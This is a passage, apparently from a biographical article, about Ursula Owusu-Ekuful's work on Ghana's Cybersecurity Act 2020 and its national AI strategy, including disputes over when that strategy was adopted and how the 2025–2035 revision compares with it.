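In 2018 and 2019 Parliament ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which obliged Ghana to set up proper arrangements against cybercrime. By 2020 the government had opened a National Cyber Security Centre and contact points where people could report attacks, according to MyJoyOnline's *Parliament approves Cybersecurity Act to promote, regulate cybersecurity activities*. Owusu-Ekuful signed the memorandum explaining the cybersecurity bill to MPs, which justified the bill on the grounds that a successful economy needs a "secured, safe and resilient national digital ecosystem". Her signature makes her the bill's sponsor, though officials may have written the text. Parliament passed the bill on 6 November 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Cybersecurity Act 2020 (Act 1038) establishing Cyber Security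 Authority*, and the president assented on 29 December.

Under the Parliament of Ghana's *Cybersecurity Act, 2020*, the new Cyber Security Authority licenses firms that sell cybersecurity services, sets technical standards and advises the government. Anyone in charge of an institution must report a cybersecurity incident within 24 hours of detecting it. The minister can designate a computer system as "critical information infrastructure" if national security or citizens' well-being depends on it, as with the systems that run banks, phone networks and public utilities. The owner must then arrange audits and send the Authority the results.

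The Act also covers sexual abuse online. Threatening to share someone's sexual images in order to coerce or extort carries ten to 25 years in prison. Sharing an intimate image without consent, with intent to cause serious distress, carries one to three years. These sections fit Owusu-Ekuful's long advocacy for women and children, but no available source says she asked for them.

Investigators need a High Court order to obtain a subscriber's details, records of who contacted whom, or the content of messages. The judge must find the request necessary and proportionate, but hears only the investigators' side, and in private. The Authority must include the number of orders and warrants in its annual report to Parliament. A looser clause requires the Authority to "intercept, disable or take-down" any digital service likely to undermine the country's cybersecurity. It follows a clause about court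 warrants, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a takedown needs a warrant.

The regulator is not very independent of the minister. The president must nominate the minister to chair its board, three other ministers sit on it, and the board has to follow the minister's written policy directives. A firm that disputes a licensing decision must complain first to the board, then to the minister, and then to a court. The minister can therefore chair the board that rejects a complaint and then decide the appeal.

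Owusu-Ekuful also held international posts in digital policy. According to her biography from the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body that promotes internet access, she served on the Commission and jointly chaired an African Union and European Union task force on the digital economy. The biography gives no dates and describes no decision that she influenced, so the posts are evidence of her standing among digital ministers but not of any particular effect on policy.

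### Drafting the 2023–2033 AI strategy

Most of the drafting of Ghana's first AI strategy took place outside the ministry. The Future Society, a US-based AI policy non-profit, led the work after winning a competitive tender run by GIZ, the German development agency. Yolanda Lannquist, The Future Society's director of AI governance, described the arrangement in a session transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 Day 2 WS 439 Afro-feminist AI governance challenges and lessons* (2022). GIZ acted through FAIR Forward, a German government programme that supports AI in Africa and Asia, and had five people on the project. No available source gives the cost.

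The Data Protection Commission, Ghana's privacy regulator, and its head, Patricia Adusei-Poku, handled the ministry's side of the work. The Ministry of Communications' *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) calls Adusei-Poku "a fundamental and mobilising leader" in its acknowledgements and commends Owusu-Ekuful as "a guiding light" who provided resources and championed AI. Thanking a minister is partly a courtesy, but the contrast suggests that Owusu-Ekuful was the project's political sponsor and Adusei-Poku ran it.

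Accounts differ on when the national AI strategy was drafted. Elikplim Sabblah, a GIZ adviser, said in 2025 that it was "initially drafted in 2020", according to *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*, a report from the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. The evidence for 2022 is much better. A steering committee settled the mission and vision at a workshop in March 2022, and more workshops followed from May to October. At the third, on 11 August, officials reviewed draft recommendations, according to The Future Society's *Cross-ministerial consultation workshop for Ghana's National AI Strategy* (2022). Some planning may have begun in 2020, but the surviving document cannot date from then because it draws on a 2021 report by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.

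The strategy has 31 recommendations under eight pillars:

- AI education and training
- AI jobs for young people
- digital infrastructure and inclusion
- access to data and its governance
- a better-connected AI community
- AI adoption in key sectors of the economy
- applied research
- AI adoption in the public sector

The largest proposal was "AI Ready Ghana", a programme to train more than a million young people by 2033. Others included five pilot projects, a research centre for Ghanaian languages, tax breaks for start-ups and negotiations with companies such as Google and Nvidia for cheaper cloud computing.

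A Responsible AI Office was to carry all this out. The government would set it up within the first year as an independent body, hosted at first by the Data Protection Commission, and would consider after three years whether to make it a full commission. Its main tasks were to coordinate ministries, companies and universities, draw up budgets and check progress every quarter. It was also to prepare for legislation, but its listed tasks did not include licensing AI systems or punishing misuse.

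### What she said about AI

Press and ministry reports of three speeches in 2024 are the best guide to her views. In January she told the New Year School, an annual public forum, that her ministry was preparing a policy to regulate AI, according to Graphic Online's *Govt develops policy to regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Aklotsoe's *Gov't Working On AI policy And Ethical Guidelines For Ghana* (2024) reports her saying that AI could improve healthcare, transport, manufacturing and energy "when properly used".

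Her fullest statement on the national AI strategy is a speech to the Communication Workers Union in Ho on 28 June, which someone else read for her. Akumatey reports in *National AI Strategy will build competitiveness for global digital market* that she presented the strategy mainly as a way to help Ghana compete in the global digital economy. She went through its pillars, promised that the state would create demand for AI through its own purchasing, and said that an ethical framework already existed.

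Her audience was more worried about jobs. The union's general secretary, Joseph Yao Hotor, counted hundreds of job cuts at large media and communications companies and said the union "strongly objects" to technology that displaces workers. She urged the union to consider retraining its members. Retraining might help workers whose jobs change, but it did not answer the union's objection to introducing the technology at all where people would lose their jobs.

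On 30 September she spoke in Accra at the launch of a UNESCO assessment of how ready Ghana was to use AI ethically. The Ministry of Communications' *Readiness Assessment Measurement (RAM)-Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence launched* (2024) quotes her as saying that she expected AI to affect every aspect of life within five years and recommending the "same careful diagnostic approach" that Ghana had taken to cybersecurity. She warned that poor digital infrastructure would leave many people behind, and connected AI to the spread of 4G and 5G. She also said that "the final decision always rests with the human, not the machine", though none of the strategy's 31 recommendations would have made that a legal requirement.

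The risk she described most clearly was unequal access. She discussed job losses only in terms of retraining, and mentioned privacy and security as aims of the data pillar. Her condition that AI be "properly used" implies some concern about misuse, but the reports give no examples. They also contain nothing from her about biased algorithms, fake videos or state surveillance, all of which the strategy lists as dangers. She may have discussed them in remarks the reports left out.

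### Whether Ghana adopted it

Sources give different dates for Ghana's national AI strategy. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the Ministry of Communications' text as enacted on 1 October 2023, though an editor has not yet reviewed the entry's machine-generated summary. Digital Policy Alert's *President launched National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026) gives the same day as the publication date. *Putting the Spotlight on Ghana's AI Strategy* (2024), a brief by the Ghanaian civil society group Penplusbytes, includes Ghana among the countries that had adopted AI strategies by 2023. CIPESA's digital rights report, *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), dates the launch to 2022.

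However, in January 2024, three months after the supposed enactment, Owusu-Ekuful said that the draft was ready but had not yet gone before the cabinet. Reporters called the document a policy, so she could have meant a separate text, but later evidence also suggests that the strategy remained a draft. In July 2025 the government was preparing to submit a "draft National AI Strategy" to Parliament, according to the United Nations development agency, UNDP (2025). In February 2026 Sam George said that the cabinet had approved Ghana's first AI strategy the week before, as MyJoyOnline (2026) reported.

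The ministry most likely finished the document by 2023, and outside observers mistook a published draft for an adopted strategy. "Enacted" would be misleading even if the cabinet had approved it, since a strategy is not a law. George had a political interest in calling his version the first, but no available source records an earlier approval. It is unclear why Owusu-Ekuful did not secure approval in the year between that speech and the NPP's departure from office. The delay had practical consequences, because the action plan had scheduled its first skills survey and the launch of AI Ready Ghana for 2023.

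### What the NDC government kept

CIPESA reported that the new government had shelved the strategy and would develop a new framework, but in practice the government revised the old one. KNUST's Responsible AI Lab coordinated the review, and its scientific director, Jerry John Kponyo, presented a draft with eight pillars at the 2025 consultation. George later credited the strategy to academia and industry, led by Kponyo and the entrepreneur Darlington Akogo (Anyetei, 2026, *Cabinet approves Ghana's national AI strategy for launch*).

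The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Communication, 2025), which covers 2025–2035, repeats whole paragraphs of the earlier text. Its account of how it was drafted still describes the 2022 workshops and about 40 interviews. One version of its vision for 2035 begins "By 2033", evidently a leftover. The acknowledgements again thank The Future Society and GIZ but do not name Owusu-Ekuful or any other minister.

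| | 2023–2033 strategy | 2025–2035 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approval | No record of any | February 2026 |
| Pillars | Eight | The same eight |
| Recommendations | 31 | 73, including some repeats |
| Body in charge | Responsible AI Office | Responsible AI Authority |
| National AI fund | None | 5 billion cedis for 2025–2030, then 15 billion for 2030–2035 |
| Young people to train by 2033 | More than 1 million | More than 1 million |

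The biggest change in the new strategy is its funding. The earlier document set no overall budget and left the Responsible AI Office to draw up budgets later. Akogo called for a national AI fund at the 2025 consultation, and the new strategy includes one, to be financed partly by contributions from mining and oil. MyJoyOnline reported that the cabinet separately approved a $250 million AI centre. These are plans, and the fund's size does not show how much the state will spend.

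The new version also has far more ambitious technical goals than the 2023–2033 strategy, which mostly sought affordable access to companies' computers, along with national data centres. It calls for GhanaChat, a language model for government staff, to keep them from sending confidential information to foreign AI systems. It also sets targets for national computing capacity of 10²¹ operations a second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the first target alone would take about a million of them, which would cost many times more than the planned AI centre.

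George's ministry also continued the UNESCO assessment, launching it again in November 2025, 14 months after the event where Owusu-Ekuful spoke, according to *Ghana launches UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment Methodology to promote ethical AI deployment* (Ghana's Ministry of Communication, 2025). The new strategy, dated December 2025, treats the assessment as unfinished.

President John Mahama launched the 2025–2035 strategy on 24 April 2026. The proposed authority has almost the same duties as the office in the earlier draft. It also has the same first-year deadline, would start inside the Data Protection Commission and would be reviewed after three years. At the launch the government still planned to create it and was again calling it the Responsible AI Office, according to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (2026). George said that his ministry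 was also working on an Emerging Technologies Bill, which would give the use of AI a legal framework.
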